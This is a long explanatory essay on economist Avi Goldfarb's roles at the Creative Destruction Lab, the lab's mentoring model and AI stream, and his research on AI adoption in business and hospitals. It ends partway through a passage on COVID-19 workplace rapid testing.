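# Avi Goldfarb's roles at the Creative Destruction Lab and Toronto's AI institutions

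## Avi Goldfarb and how the Creative Destruction Lab works

Avi Goldfarb is an economist and professor of marketing at the University of Toronto's Rotman School of Management. Since 2015 he has been chief data scientist of the Creative Destruction Lab (CDL), a program for early-stage science-based companies, and since 2018 he has held the Rotman Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare. His best-known idea is that artificial intelligence amounts to a fall in the cost of prediction. With Rotman colleagues Ajay Agrawal and Joshua Gans, he wrote *Prediction Machines* (2018) and *Power and Prediction* (2022), which explain the economics of AI to business readers.

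Goldfarb studied the economics of the internet before he turned to AI. His CV (Goldfarb, 2022) lists a 2002 PhD in economics from Northwestern University, with a dissertation on advertising-supported internet markets, and a first post at Rotman the same year. In *The Disruptive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an episode of the podcast Adventures in Machine Learning, he recalled how he chose the subject. He had written a graduate paper on the decline of Schlitz beer and was considering cigarette advertising for the next one when he realized he did not want to be "the beer and cigarettes guy." It was the late 1990s and nobody knew much about the internet, so anything he found out would be new. Over the next decade and more, his papers covered the internet and local wages, online shopping, and online advertising and how privacy rules affect it. He wrote much of the advertising and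 privacy work with the economist Catherine Tucker.

### Prediction, judgment and general-purpose technology

Throughout his work on AI, Goldfarb uses "prediction" to mean using available data to fill in missing information. That information can be about the present, as when a doctor diagnoses a disease from a scan. He uses "judgment" to mean deciding how much each possible outcome is worth.

Deciding whether to carry an umbrella shows the difference. Suppose the prediction is a 30 percent chance of rain. The decision also depends on how much a person minds getting soaked compared with carrying the umbrella all day. Someone who minds getting soaked five times as much should take the umbrella (0.3 × 5 = 1.5, which is more than 1), while someone who minds it only twice as much should leave the umbrella at home (0.3 × 2 = 0.6). A better forecast would help both of them, but neither can learn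 from it how bad it is to get wet.

A general-purpose technology is one that is used across the economy and prompts further inventions in the industries that use it. Goldfarb's example on the podcast was electricity. Electric light allowed much bigger buildings with more interior space, which in turn called for new ways of generating and delivering power. He attributes electricity's huge economic effect more to this back-and-forth between the industries that supply a technology and those that use it than to the first invention.

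### A year in the program

Agrawal founded CDL at Rotman in 2012. According to Poets&Quants for Execs' *Creative Destruction Lab, Once A Refuge For 'Misfit' MBAs, Has Generated Billions*, his research had led him to think that scientists who start companies fail mainly because they do not know what to work on first. His office had also become a hangout for MBA students who wanted to start a business but had no technology to build one on. He put together a small free program with about a dozen of them, brought in scientists from around the campus who had inventions but did not know how to sell them, and invited experienced entrepreneurs and investors to advise.

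The thinking behind this is that good business advice is hard to buy. Sariri, Gatov and colleagues (2024), in *Database, Methodological Tools, and Research Opportunities*, a paper that Goldfarb co-wrote, quote CDL's own phrase for the problem, a "failure in the market for judgment." First-time founders need to know how to build a company, and there is hardly a market for that knowledge outside the help that comes with an investor's money. ("Judgment" is looser here than in the umbrella example. It means business sense.)

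Goldfarb did not found the lab. Creative Destruction Lab (2026) names only Agrawal as its founder in its announcements, and Goldfarb's CV lists no post there before 2015. But in 2025 the host of the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's podcast *Canada's Economy, Explained* said that Goldfarb had co-founded CDL with Agrawal and Gans. The mistake is easy to make because the three men write books together and Goldfarb himself says "our lab" when he talks about 2012.

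In an interview for the Winter 2018 issue of *Rotman Management*, the Rotman School's magazine, Agrawal said the typical founder had just finished a PhD in engineering or computer science after years on a single problem, and most companies arrived with a working prototype or a proof of concept. In *The Economics of Advice*, Sariri (2025) found that 55 percent of the 253 companies in the 2018–19 intake had at least one founder with a PhD, but only 23 percent had a prototype, so "proof of concept" must be a broad category. A weak business case does not rule a company out. In Creative Destruction Lab's *With 16 streams in 10 locations CDL celebrates its 10th program year*, Agrawal describes the perfect applicant as having "a great technology and a terrible business plan."

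The program runs for nine months, and founders and mentors meet for a full day every eight weeks. The mentors are volunteer entrepreneurs and investors, whom CDL still called Fellows and Associates in 2018. About a week before each meeting, they receive a short file on every company, with its finances, its progress and the goals its founders propose next. In the morning, the founders meet privately with four to six mentors, who critique those goals in detail. In the afternoon, everyone moves to a lecture room, where the mentors debate the goals in front of the founders while a professor moderates.

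Each company leaves that room with three objectives for the next eight weeks, and it is supposed to work on nothing else. An objective can concern the technology, the business or hiring. Agrawal reasoned that a founder faces a thousand things to do, and that people who have built companies before can pick out the two or three that matter now. Sariri compared the goals founders proposed with the ones mentors recommended. Founders leaned toward carrying out their ideas and gathering money and staff, while mentors pushed them to do research first, by studying the market or running a test with customers.

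Then the founders leave, and the moderator asks for a show of hands, one company at a time. A mentor who raises a hand promises to meet that company for an hour every other week until the next session, eight weeks later. This commits the mentor to about four hours, which is also the figure Sariri gives. Mentors may not send a junior colleague instead, so few volunteer for each company. In the 2018–19 intake, companies most often got one mentor, and the average was 1.6.

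If no mentor raises a hand for a company, it is out of the remaining sessions, though it can still come to other CDL events. Agrawal added a stricter rule that at least one company must leave at every meeting. If every company gets a hand, CDL asks mentors to pledge more time. A company can therefore do everything its mentors asked and still lose its place to others that impressed them more. CDL has kept the elimination as it has spread to other universities. Robinson (2024), in *A (Session) Day in the Life of The Creative Destruction Lab*, watched nearly 40 companies wait for a "hand-raise" in Wisconsin, and Mays Business School (2025) reported the same vote at the first session of the new Texas site.

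CDL charges the companies no fees and takes no shares in them. Mentors can invest, and Agrawal said that most of the companies that succeed raise money from mentors. This partly explains why busy people volunteer. Mentors see whether the founders meet the goals they set every eight weeks, so they can judge the founders' ability to deliver better than an investor who hears one pitch.

MBA students take part through a second-year elective. Gans, CDL's chief economist at the time of the interview, taught them a framework for entrepreneurial strategy, and they then worked with the founders on financial models, possible markets and growth plans. The students have to find the facts themselves, whereas an ordinary business-school case supplies them in a thirty-page handout.

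Agrawal's example of the whole process was Validere. One of its founders had developed a technique at Harvard for identifying the properties of a liquid on the spot, instead of sending a sample to a laboratory as is usual. The founders came to CDL planning to sell the technology to the luxury perfume industry as a way to detect counterfeits. The mentors loved the technology but hated the business plan. They asked the MBA students to find the industry where the technology would be worth the most, and the students suggested oil and gas. One of the mentors, Chen Fong, a radiologist and investor from Calgary, flew the founders there and drove them around the city to meet oil and gas executives. Validere won some significant customers and, having earlier failed to raise capital, now had more willing investors than it could take.

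Agrawal picked that story because it is a good one. The same interview also covers UDIO, a company that followed its mentors' advice about customers too but did not survive. UDIO was building robotic bees to pollinate crops, and its mentors told the founder, Katya Kudashkina, that revenue was too far off and that she needed to be closer to her customers. She moved to California to learn the business from almond farmers, but ran out of money before she had any sales and closed the company.

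### Growth, and what "equity value created" measures

CDL's first intake, in September 2012, brought 25 companies and seven mentors together in one small room. The goal was to help create $50 million in equity value within five years. Agrawal said that equity value had passed $1.4 billion by June 2017. CDL reported $15 billion as it entered its tenth year and about US$30 billion by September 2024.

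The Creative Destruction Lab (CDL) has 26 programs at 16 university-hosted sites, and about 15,000 companies have applied since it started. These are the most recent counts, from Hemmadi (2026), *The Creative Destruction Lab is using data to reveal what makes startups successful*, an August article in the Canadian business publication The Logic. Sariri and colleagues put the number admitted through the 2023–24 academic year at 3,565, about one applicant in four. The 16 sites are in ten countries, and the newest, in Doha, is the first in Asia. The network has also lost sites. Atlanta and Oxford were on CDL's list as it entered its tenth year but not on the list of February 2026.

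The billions of dollars in value that CDL reports are harder to interpret than its head counts. "Equity value created" is CDL's own measure of its performance. University of Calgary's *$1.3 billion and counting…* (2022), an article about the CDL site there, defines it as the total increase in a company's value "due to their participation in the CDL program." But the figure is calculated from what companies raise and what they are worth after they leave, so it doesn't show what they would have been worth if they had never applied. CDL picks promising companies, and its mentors then drop the ones they find least promising, so some of the survivors would surely have done well anyway. Other programs can also claim some of the credit, since 69 percent of the companies told CDL that they had taken part in another startup program.

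The valuations are also less certain than a dollar total suggests. Nearly all come from private deals, because no CDL company was listed on a stock exchange until the quantum computing firm Xanadu went public in March 2026, as Creative Destruction Lab (2026) reported. When the terms of a deal are unknown, Sariri and colleagues value the company at four times the money it raised. Most companies add nothing to the total. Of the 3,565 admitted, 789 later raised money, at an average valuation of US$36.2 million. Their combined valuation is about US$28.6 billion, so roughly a fifth of the companies account for almost all of the US$30 billion.

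Better evidence on whether the mentoring works comes from Sariri's study of the 2018–19 intake. Mentors give more hours to companies that already look strong, so Sariri used the mentors' calendars to separate the effect of mentoring from the quality of the company. CDL's staff match each company with suitable mentors, some of whom later miss a session because of other commitments that presumably have nothing to do with how good the company is. Companies whose mentors were away got less help. Sariri estimates that an extra hour of mentoring made a company about 3 percent more likely to raise more than the median for its field, and about 1 percent more likely to be in business four years later. Those are large effects for a single hour, and a mentor who raises a hand for a company commits to four hours.

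Sariri previously led CDL's research group, according to The Logic, and so is not an outsider, but the study's method is careful. Its main limit is that every company in the sample had been admitted to CDL, so it compares more mentoring with less and cannot measure the effect of joining CDL. A smaller study of 84 companies in the program, described in an EIX article by its researchers, is less flattering to CDL. It found that founders who were willing to take advice did no better than founders who resisted it. The two findings could both be true, because some founders who ignore their mentors may know their own business better, and a mentor who spends time with a company can bring it introductions and money even if the founder does not listen.

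## Chief data scientist of the lab and its AI startup stream

Goldfarb was writing papers with Agrawal before CDL existed. His CV lists one from 2008 on communication costs and university research, and later ones on crowdfunding. Goldfarb says he became CDL's chief data scientist in 2015, and the lab still listed him in that role in August 2026.

It is unclear what the chief data scientist does. CDL publishes the title without a job description, and Goldfarb's CV and official biographies do not include one. The lab does have work that would suit the title. The Government of Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists a $17 million federal contribution to CDL from 2018, partly for a project that uses AI to study why startups succeed, but it does not mention Goldfarb. He co-wrote the 2024 paper on CDL's database of companies. In 2021 he published a paper on commercial uses of quantum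 computing with Francesco Bova, who is now CDL-Toronto's chief quantum economist. My best guess is that the chief data scientist's job is a research post.

Goldfarb also led the Toronto site for a time. In November 2025 Creative Destruction Lab listed him as both site lead of CDL-Toronto and chief data scientist. Each site's academic leads and staff are responsible for recruitment, the sessions and the streams. Goldfarb's CV of April 2022 does not include the site lead post, so he presumably took it on later. By June 2026 Creative Destruction Lab listed Avni Shah as Toronto's site lead and Megan Badley as co-lead, with Goldfarb as chief data scientist only. *Prof. Avi Goldfarb*, a short biography from Hebrew University of Jerusalem, lists him as site lead and does not mention data science.

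### How the AI stream began

Chematria, later renamed Atomwise, was one of the companies in CDL's first year. Its founder, Abe Heifets, had a Toronto PhD in computer science and biology. He wanted to discover drugs by using deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) to predict which molecules would bind to which proteins. Goldfarb said on Adventures in Machine Learning that the idea "just seemed insane" in 2012.

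While Agrawal was working with Heifets, a team of Toronto graduate students also used deep learning to win ImageNet, a competition in which computers identify objects in pictures. In the University of Toronto's *'We will have raised Canada's game'*, a shorter version of the Winter 2018 *Rotman Management* interview, Agrawal recalled that the team won by so much that every finalist used its technique the following year.

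More founders then came to CDL with the same technique. Agrawal told The Peak, a Canadian business newsletter, in 2026 that one was predicting fraud in financial transactions and another was looking for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in 30-second audio clips. A third was using surveillance video to predict risks to people's homes. The technique was working on otherwise unrelated problems, and Agrawal began to study it in 2014.

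Gans pushed for a stream reserved for AI companies. Others objected that this was too narrow, that there were too few AI startups to fill it, and that investors were not interested. The first two objections soon looked weak. Gans had also expected difficulty, but "we got a ton of applications," he told Ethier (2018) in *Rotman’s Creative Destruction Lab Blossoms Into $1.2B Engine*.

CDL also started an annual conference, "Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence," to win over the doubters and teach Canadian business people about the field. Agrawal hosted it with Shivon Zilis, an investor at Bloomberg Beta who had mapped the companies working on machine learning. The first conference, on December 15, 2015, sold out. According to University of Toronto's *Machine learning and the market for intelligence*, Agrawal told the audience that nobody knew whether an AI revolution was coming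 or this was only a break in the "AI winter," the long period when funders and researchers had lost interest. Zilis showed them a tractor that used cameras to determine whether each lettuce plant needed pesticide. Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto computer scientist whose lab had made many of the advances in deep learning, gave an academic lecture and also suggested using the technology to replace real estate agents.

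Sources disagree about when the first AI companies entered the program. In the Winter 2018 interview, Agrawal said that CDL had doubled from 25 companies to 50 "last year" by adding an AI cohort, which would mean the fall of 2016. But the Rotman School of Management announced in December 2015 that the AI program had started that fall and had doubled the intake, and CDL's own history also dates the doubling to 2015–16. The earlier date fits the later numbers better, since CDL already had 50 AI companies by October 2016, according to University of Toronto's *2016 marks important turning point for artificial intelligence* (2016), and Agrawal said it accepted 100 the year after. He seems to have conflated two years. The timing of the funding may have added to the confusion, since a Rotman School fund made its first investment in the AI and quantum streams, $4.1 million, in 2016.

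The AI stream made CDL more international. In CDL's first year, all the companies were from Ontario and all the mentors were Canadian. After the stream began, founders applied from around the world, and some mentors flew in every eight weeks. William Tunstall-Pedoe came from Cambridge, England. He had founded Evi, whose technology Amazon bought and used in its Alexa assistant. Barney Pell, who had led an AI team at NASA and sold a company to Microsoft, came from San Francisco.

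### From the lab to *Prediction Machines*

Goldfarb tells the story of his own move to AI as a matter of counting. CDL had one AI company in 2012 and a couple more the next year. The year after that, "something like 20 or 25" companies came through calling themselves AI companies. He, Agrawal and Gans had all studied the internet when it was new, he said, and they decided that this was the next technology of that kind. (Agrawal describes his own field as the economics of science.)

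His dates are slightly off. Counting from 2012, the jump to 20 or 25 AI companies would have come in 2014–15, a year before the AI stream opened. He may be remembering the first AI cohort, which was about that size. If so, CDL partly caused the jump, because it had just set aside about 25 places for AI companies. The earlier arrivals are better evidence of a rise in AI startups, since Heifets and the founders who followed him came to a program that had not asked for AI companies.

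Goldfarb's time at Stanford was probably a second influence. His CV lists him as a visiting scholar at its business school in 2015–16, which would have put him in Silicon Valley as investors there were turning to AI. He does not mention the visit in his account of how he came to the subject, so its importance is an inference from the dates. The visit probably also kept him away from Toronto for much of the AI stream's first year.

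The founders whom the three economists advised needed customers, and most of those customers would be established businesses. Gans told Ethier that the economists asked themselves how to advise entrepreneurs on the way "established parts of the economy" would adopt AI. To answer that, they needed to know what a drug discovery company and a fraud detection company were both selling, and they decided it was prediction.

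They presented the idea publicly before the book came out. At the October 2016 conference, Agrawal said that the cost of prediction was about to fall dramatically, which would reduce the demand for people who predict and increase it for people who exercise judgment. The three also wrote about it in the *Harvard Business Review* that year. In April 2017, Goldfarb presented the research at MIT as CDL's chief data scientist. Klein (2017), in *How AI Can Lead to Better Predictions*, reported his example of a self-driving car, which does not look like a prediction problem. Engineers record what human drivers do (steer, brake, accelerate) and what the car's sensors detect at the time, and the software learns to predict what a human driver would do next.

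At MIT, Goldfarb used "judgment" broadly, for anything that affects a decision other than prediction or data, including ethics and emotional intelligence. The narrower meaning in the umbrella example came later and is easier to use because it can go into a calculation.

In *Prediction Machines*, published in April 2018, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb applied a standard idea from economics. When something gets cheaper, people use more of it and will pay more for whatever goes with it. If coffee gets cheaper, for example, people buy more sugar. The three expected that as prediction got cheaper, data, judgment and the ability to act on a decision would become more valuable. "We got in on the ground floor," Goldfarb said of their timing. In 2019 they also edited an academic collection, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*.

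### Why adoption was slower than they expected

"We were wrong," Goldfarb and his co-authors write in the preface to *Power and Prediction* (2022), as quoted in IET's *Book review Power and Prediction*. They had misjudged how quickly businesses would use AI, though they still saw it as cheap prediction.

In *Power and prediction*, a University of Toronto interview about the book of the same name, Goldfarb said that he and his co-authors had written their first book thinking a revolution was about to happen. It did happen at Google, Amazon and a few other companies, but by 2021 most of the businesses they dealt with had found only small improvements, which had not affected their profits. In slides also titled *Power and Prediction*, Goldfarb (2022) said that only 10 percent of firms reported any benefit from their spending on AI.

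The authors chose the explanation that AI was as important as electricity and would take about as long to spread, over the alternative that it was less important than they had thought. Edison patented his light bulb in 1880, and it took a little over 40 years for most American factories and homes to have electricity. Early on, factory owners who switched from steam saved some fuel but changed nothing else. The larger gains came when people designed new factories for electric power. A steam-powered factory had to be built around its engine, but electricity let people put machines wherever suited the work, in a light, one-story building.

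Verafin, a company based in St. John's, Newfoundland, sells fraud detection software that banks could use without redesigning how they worked. Nasdaq bought it for $2.75 billion in 2020, making it the first Canadian AI company to reach a billion-dollar valuation, according to VentureBeat's *How AI adoption has yet to reveal its real potential*. Banks were already trying to predict fraud, and they had the data, software and staff to deal with suspicious transactions. They lacked only better predictions, which Goldfarb called the "one missing link." He and his co-authors call this kind of product a point solution. Verafin's success is perhaps a little awkward for a Toronto lab known for spotting AI companies early, because it happened in a city that industry analysts had ignored.

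Most firms are not so lucky. Goldfarb and his coauthors use insurance as an example in VentureBeat. An insurer can use AI to set premiums or process claims, and many do. But if it can predict which houses are likely to flood or catch fire, it could also help the owners prevent the damage. That would be worth more to customers, but it would threaten a business that makes its money from premiums. The insurer would have to change its product, its sales targets and probably its staff, and the people who do well under the current arrangement have good reason to resist. Goldfarb thinks startups have an advantage because they have no old system to defend.

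How should an old company begin, then? When a host of Adventures in Machine Learning asked about a firm that is 150 years old and 25 years behind on technology, Goldfarb gave an order of questions in which AI comes late:

1. What is the company's mission, and what would it mean to serve its customers well?
2. Which of its standard procedures serve that mission, and which only make up for failing at it?
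3. What predictions would let it do better?
4. Does it have, or can it get, enough data to make those predictions?
5. Which technical methods should it use?

His example was the airport. The airports that travelers rate highest, such as Seoul Incheon and Singapore, cost billions of dollars and have wonderful shops and restaurants, and some have theaters and greenhouses. The very rich fly from private terminals that look like sheds, which are good enough because they walk straight through to the plane. Nobody wants to spend time at an airport, so in Goldfarb's view nearly all of that architecture compensates passengers for a failure to get them into the air. Passengers arrive early because they can't tell how long the trip and the security line will take. If they could predict those times well enough, they could arrive just in time.

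A company that began with its data would probably never arrive at this redesign. It would use AI to decide, from its sales records, which shops to put near which gates. But the example also shows why redesign is slow. Airports earn a lot of money from shops and restaurants full of people who came early, and an accurate forecast would let those people arrive later.

Agrawal thinks that most firms are still at the early stage in 2026. He told The Peak that the "vast majority" keep their existing processes and use AI to automate some steps and cut some costs. He compares them to a company that gets a dozen Nobel Prize winners for a year and has no idea what to ask them to do. He gave no figures, and he has written a book arguing this view, which may influence his judgment. Still, he and Goldfarb made the same complaint in 2022, and AI has improved enormously since then.

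### What the lab shows, and what job postings add

CDL gave Goldfarb an early but unrepresentative view of AI. Companies choose to apply, CDL interviews a shortlist, a committee selects from it, and mentors later drop some of the companies admitted. The Rotman School of Management reported that by May 2016 CDL had accepted more than 125 companies and 45 had graduated, though some of the others may still have been in the program. The growth in AI companies from about 25 to 50 to 100 also reflects the number of places CDL offered, and would have been much the same if interest in AI had grown twice as fast or half as fast.

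A bigger problem is that startups are on the supply side. When founders apply the same technique to drugs, fraud and Alzheimer's disease, that is good evidence that it can be used widely, but very weak evidence that drug companies, banks and hospitals will buy it or change how they work once they have. Goldfarb and his coauthors admit to a similar mistake in *Power and Prediction*, writing that their focus on what prediction machines could do had "blinded us to the probability of actual commercial deployments." I would not attribute all of that mistake to the lab, since many people with no connection to startups were just as optimistic in 2018.

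Goldfarb also saw how businesses used AI through a course he taught with Agrawal and Gans for executives from established organizations. By 2021, the three were disappointed in the businesses they dealt with, but not in the startups.

CDL has since begun working more closely with the users of AI. Its Putting AI to Work program tries to get AI into large companies. In October 2025, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *OpenAI and Creative Destruction Lab team to help charities adopt AI* on a 12-month version for five charities, including the Canadian Cancer Society. CDL's staff help the charities plan, and OpenAI's engineers help them build the tools. A separate partnership with OpenAI is for startups. In an undated notice, Creative Destruction Lab promised its companies OpenAI credits and higher usage limits on its models. A select group will also get hands-on technical help and early access to research,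 and can give OpenAI feedback on its products. This should help the founders, but it will also make the choices of CDL's companies less reliable evidence of which AI technology startups would choose for themselves.

Goldfarb's best answer to the problem is *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022), a study of online job postings rather than CDL's companies. Bledi Taska worked at Burning Glass Technologies, which collects such postings. An employer that advertises for someone with machine learning skills presumably plans to use machine learning, whether or not it has heard of CDL. Canada's social science research council and the Sloan Foundation paid for the work.

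Goldfarb and his colleagues wanted a test that managers could use early. Economists usually recognize a general-purpose technology decades after it emerges, too late to help anyone decide whether to invest. Job postings appear as soon as employers start hiring, and they show which industries need a skill and for what kind of work. The researchers used them to compare several emerging technologies, because machine learning was one of many that people were calling the next electricity. They then checked their approach against the established methods, which rely on patents.

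They found that machine learning was relatively likely to be a general-purpose technology, but only as part of a cluster with other data science technologies, because it is useful only in combination with tools for collecting and handling data. Goldfarb said on the podcast that they had "really hoped the answer would be yes" but got a more complicated one. The finding fits the argument of *Power and Prediction*, since a firm without those tools cannot just buy a prediction and use it. Goldfarb and his co-authors also used job postings to study hospitals, where the results were less encouraging.

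Job postings show that a firm wants to hire, but not that it has changed how it works or made any money from AI. They also miss firms that buy finished software and need no specialists to run it. This omission matters more now than when the paper came out in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, because a company can now start using AI by paying for a subscription.

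## The Rotman Chair in Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare

In April 2018, the Rotman School of Management announced a $6 million gift from the Rotman family for its work in health care and life sciences. The money pays for three professorships, including one in AI and health care, and supports research, scholarships and study tours. That October, the school named Goldfarb the first holder of the AI chair. In the school's announcement, the dean, Tiff Macklem, said "AI is a powerful prediction machine," echoing the title of the book Goldfarb had co-written that year.

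Macklem expected Goldfarb to explore the use of AI in health care, and the whole gift was meant for research and teaching on the health sector's problems. The school did not announce specific duties, a salary or a term for the chair, or its share of the $6 million. Goldfarb remained a professor of marketing. His CV also lists an Ellison professorship in marketing from 2015 to 2019, so he seems to have held both titles for about a year.

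Goldfarb is an economist, not a clinician, and all three of his degrees are in economics. Most of his health research is about how hospitals adopt new technology. He studied this before he held the chair, in a 2014 paper on health information technology with David Dranove, Chris Forman and Shane Greenstein. He also teaches hospital managers, and his CV lists a leadership program for academic hospitals from 2018 and an online course on health care analytics from 2021.

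### Few hospitals were hiring for AI

His main health paper from the early years of the chair, *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care?* (2020), uses the same kind of job-postings data as his study of general-purpose technologies. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis called it a puzzle that hospitals were hardly hiring anyone to work on medical AI when the press was full of stories about it.

The conference draft, *Machine Learning in Healthcare?*, uses about 93 million American job postings from 2015 to 2018 and matches 1.84 million of them to 4,556 hospitals. Postings counted as AI jobs if they asked for skills in artificial intelligence, machine learning or natural language processing. This generous definition included a "Population Management Educator" job because the posting mentioned IBM's Watson software.

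Even so, they found only 1,479 AI postings, at 126 hospitals. That is about 1 hospital job in 1,250, compared with 1 in 174 in finance and insurance and 1 in 72 in the information industry. Health care and social assistance had the second-lowest rate of the 20 industries in the data.

Hospitals posted few AI jobs, and most of those were administrative. Clinical jobs made up 60 percent of all hospital postings, but only 105 of the AI postings were clinical, while 965 were administrative. Roughly 1 in 10,500 clinical postings and 1 in 650 administrative postings were for AI jobs. Coverage of AI in healthcare in newspapers and popular books of the time, by contrast, was mainly about reading scans and diagnosing disease.

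### Why hospitals lagged

Goldfarb and his colleagues listed several possible reasons for the lag. He and Florenta Teodoridis took up the question again in a March 2022 essay for the Brookings Institution, *Why is AI adoption in health care lagging?*

One reason was that the technology was young, but that cannot explain much of the gap between industries, because banks were hiring for the same technology.

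Regulation is a more plausible explanation, since health care has strict rules about medical products and patient records. But rules about medical products would mainly hold back clinical AI, and hospitals were also behind in administration, where their rate of 1 job in 650 was still far below the rate for finance as a whole.

The researchers also pointed to management. A hospital that buys a prediction tool has to work out who will see the prediction, what they will do about it and which old procedure it replaces. Economists call this work "co-invention," and factory owners faced the same problem with electricity. Large organizations can usually spare more people for it, which fits the finding that larger hospitals were more likely to advertise AI jobs. Hospitals in larger counties were also more likely to advertise them.

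AI may also not have been very useful to hospitals yet. Job postings cannot test this, because a hospital would post no AI jobs whether it saw no use for AI or wanted it but could not manage the change.

Another possibility was that hospitals used more AI than the postings suggested, because postings miss software that a hospital buys ready-made.

The last reason was incentives, the only one for which the researchers offered their own evidence. Some hospitals pay doctors a salary, and others pay them a fee for each service. Doctors paid by fee have more to lose from a machine that performs the service. After adjusting for hospital size and location, the researchers found that the odds that a job posting listed AI skills were about 2.3 times as high at hospitals that paid salaries.

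They checked whether these hospitals were simply better run. If so, teaching hospitals, which people often regard as better, should also have hired more for AI, but they did not. The salary difference also disappeared for research jobs, where AI helps doctors who do research and does not threaten anyone's income.

The researchers called this evidence "suggestive," which is fair. Its weak point is that the difference was largest in administrative jobs, since a surgeon who earns fees has no obvious reason to fear better billing software. In clinical jobs, where the argument should be strongest, the difference was smaller and was based on only 105 postings. The researchers also did not know who made each hiring decision, so they could not tell whether that person had anything to lose.

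### Decision support, automation and liability

Whether AI threatens a clinician depends partly on how much of the decision it takes over. Trevor Jamieson and Goldfarb discussed this in a 2019 *BMJ Quality & Safety* paper, "Clinical Considerations When Applying Machine Learning to Decision-Support Tasks vs. Automation."

Suppose software examines a scan and estimates a 5 percent chance of a tumor. If it is a decision-support tool, it gives the estimate to a doctor, who decides with the patient whether to do a biopsy. If the hospital has automated the decision, the software orders a biopsy when the estimate is above a cutoff, which someone must choose in advance. That choice is a judgment in Goldfarb's sense. A 5 percent chance is high enough if missing a tumor is 30 times as bad as doing a biopsy (0.05 × 30 = 1.5, which is more than 1), but not if it is only 10 times as bad.

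Automation therefore moves the judgment from the doctor at the bedside to whoever sets the cutoff, who has never met the patient. A doctor can adjust for each patient, such as a frail one who may need a different cutoff because a biopsy would be dangerous. Automation also puts the doctor's job at more risk, and the job-postings study cites Jamieson and Goldfarb for this point.

A hospital that uses either kind of tool also risks lawsuits. If the software misses a tumor, the patient might sue the doctor, the hospital or the software company, and a hospital that cannot predict who will pay may decide not to buy the software. In 2022 Goldfarb wrote a paper with Ariel Dora Stern, Timo Minssen and W. Nicholson Price II in *NEJM Catalyst* on how liability insurance could encourage responsible use of AI in health care.

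Insurance could do this in two ways. It replaces a loss of unknown size with a premium that a hospital can budget for. And if insurers charge less to cover well-tested tools, hospitals have a reason to buy those tools and developers have a reason to test them. But insurers set prices from past claims, and a new tool has none, so they may charge too much at first or refuse to cover it.

### Hospitals now use more AI

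More hospitals have adopted AI since 2018. Goldfarb, He and Teodoridis (2025) measured adoption in three ways in *Patterns of Artificial Intelligence Adoption by Hospitals*. In an American Hospital Association survey, 27 percent of hospitals reported using AI in their operations. Employment records showed workers with AI skills at 14 percent of hospitals, and 8 percent had researchers who published on AI.

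PYMNTS's *Artificial Intelligence Adoption in the Healthcare Industry* (2025) dates the 27 percent figure to 2022 and compares it with 2.8 percent in 2015–2018. This comparison exaggerates the growth, because the earlier figure counts hospitals that advertised AI jobs, while the later one counts hospitals that reported using AI in a survey. The 14 percent figure is more comparable to the earlier one, and it is still about five times as high.

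Large hospitals and those in metropolitan areas were still ahead in adopting AI. In earlier work with Forman and Greenstein, Goldfarb had found that a city location could partly make up for a firm's small size when businesses were adopting the internet, presumably because small firms could find expertise nearby. He and his colleagues found no sign that a city location did the same for small hospitals adopting AI.

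Hospitals' use of AI has grown a lot since 2022. *71% of Hospitals Now Use Predictive AI, But a Digital Divide Remains* (Pennic, 2025) gives the share using predictive AI in 2024, citing a brief from the American Hospital Association and the federal health technology office. In a survey of 2,174 hospitals that JUCM summarized, 31.5 percent had generative AI, which writes text, in their electronic health records in 2024, and another 24.7 percent planned to add it within a year. By 2025, nearly two-thirds of the American hospitals that use Epic's records software had AI tools that turn conversations between patients and clinicians into notes.

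The survey of generative AI also found that hospitals with predictive AI in their records were 26 percentage points more likely to have generative AI or be planning it. This is roughly consistent with the co-invention argument, since a hospital that has learned to fit one AI tool into its work should find the next one easier. But the difference could also arise because rich hospitals buy new technology earlier.

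Many of these tools come with the records software, so job postings would miss them. Digital Health Insights' *As AI proliferates, is healthcare actually leading the race for once?* (2025) cites industry reports that health care now outpaces other industries in adopting AI. That would be a big change from second-last place, although an industry that starts near zero can grow fastest and still be behind.

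Doctors' uses of AI have changed less. A 2024 American Medical Association survey, cited in PBS's *AI in health care could save lives and money but not yet*, found that 66 percent of American physicians had used AI, up from 38 percent a year earlier, but mostly for administrative or low-risk work. Goldfarb and his colleagues had seen the same preference for administrative work in job postings from 2015–2018. This preference fits their argument about incentives, because software that writes a doctor's notes saves time without taking away the doctor's fee. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that hospitals start where a mistake does the least harm.

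In 2020 Goldfarb and his colleagues could not reliably link AI to better care or greater efficiency, because so few hospitals used it. Aydin, Agac and colleagues (2026) had more data for *AI Adoption and Hospital Performance*, which used the 2022 survey to study 2,979 American hospitals. Those with more AI were more efficient and had more patients, but the financial results were mixed. Busy, well-run hospitals are also more likely to buy AI, so the study does not show that AI caused these differences.

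### The CDL Rapid Screening Consortium

Goldfarb's most widely read health paper may be one unrelated to AI. It came out of the CDL Rapid Screening Consortium, a nonprofit project in which businesses, researchers and governments set up regular COVID-19 testing at Canadian workplaces. Goldfarb's CV lists him as the consortium's vice president for data from 2021. He had been interested in the problem since at least May 2020, when he co-wrote a guide for *MIT Technology Review* on reopening workplaces safely.

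Air Canada, Rogers and Loblaw were among the large employers in the pilot. The Welland Tribune's *Rapid COVID tests key tool for offices* reported that 275 workplaces in Nova Scotia, together employing more than 50,000 people, soon agreed to join. That was nearly a tenth of the province's workforce. Jeff Larsen, who led CDL's Atlantic site, explained that if nobody knows who has the virus, everyone has to go into lockdown, but with widespread testing the response can be more targeted.

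Workers without symptoms took rapid antigen tests, which are faster but less reliable than laboratory PCR tests. Those who tested positive stayed home, usually for a day, until a PCR test confirmed or ruled out infection. A rapid test is a prediction in Goldfarb's sense, since it supplies missing information about who is infected, but the screening used no machine learning. The hard part was getting tests to hundreds of workplaces, recording the results and acting on them quickly.

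Employers worried about false positives, which send healthy people home. Gans, Goldfarb and four colleagues reported on them in a letter in *JAMA* in January 2022. The data covered 903,408 rapid tests at 537 workplaces between January and October 2021. Only 1,322 were positive, and the consortium had PCR results for 1,103 of those. PCR contradicted the rapid test in 462 of them, or 42 percent.

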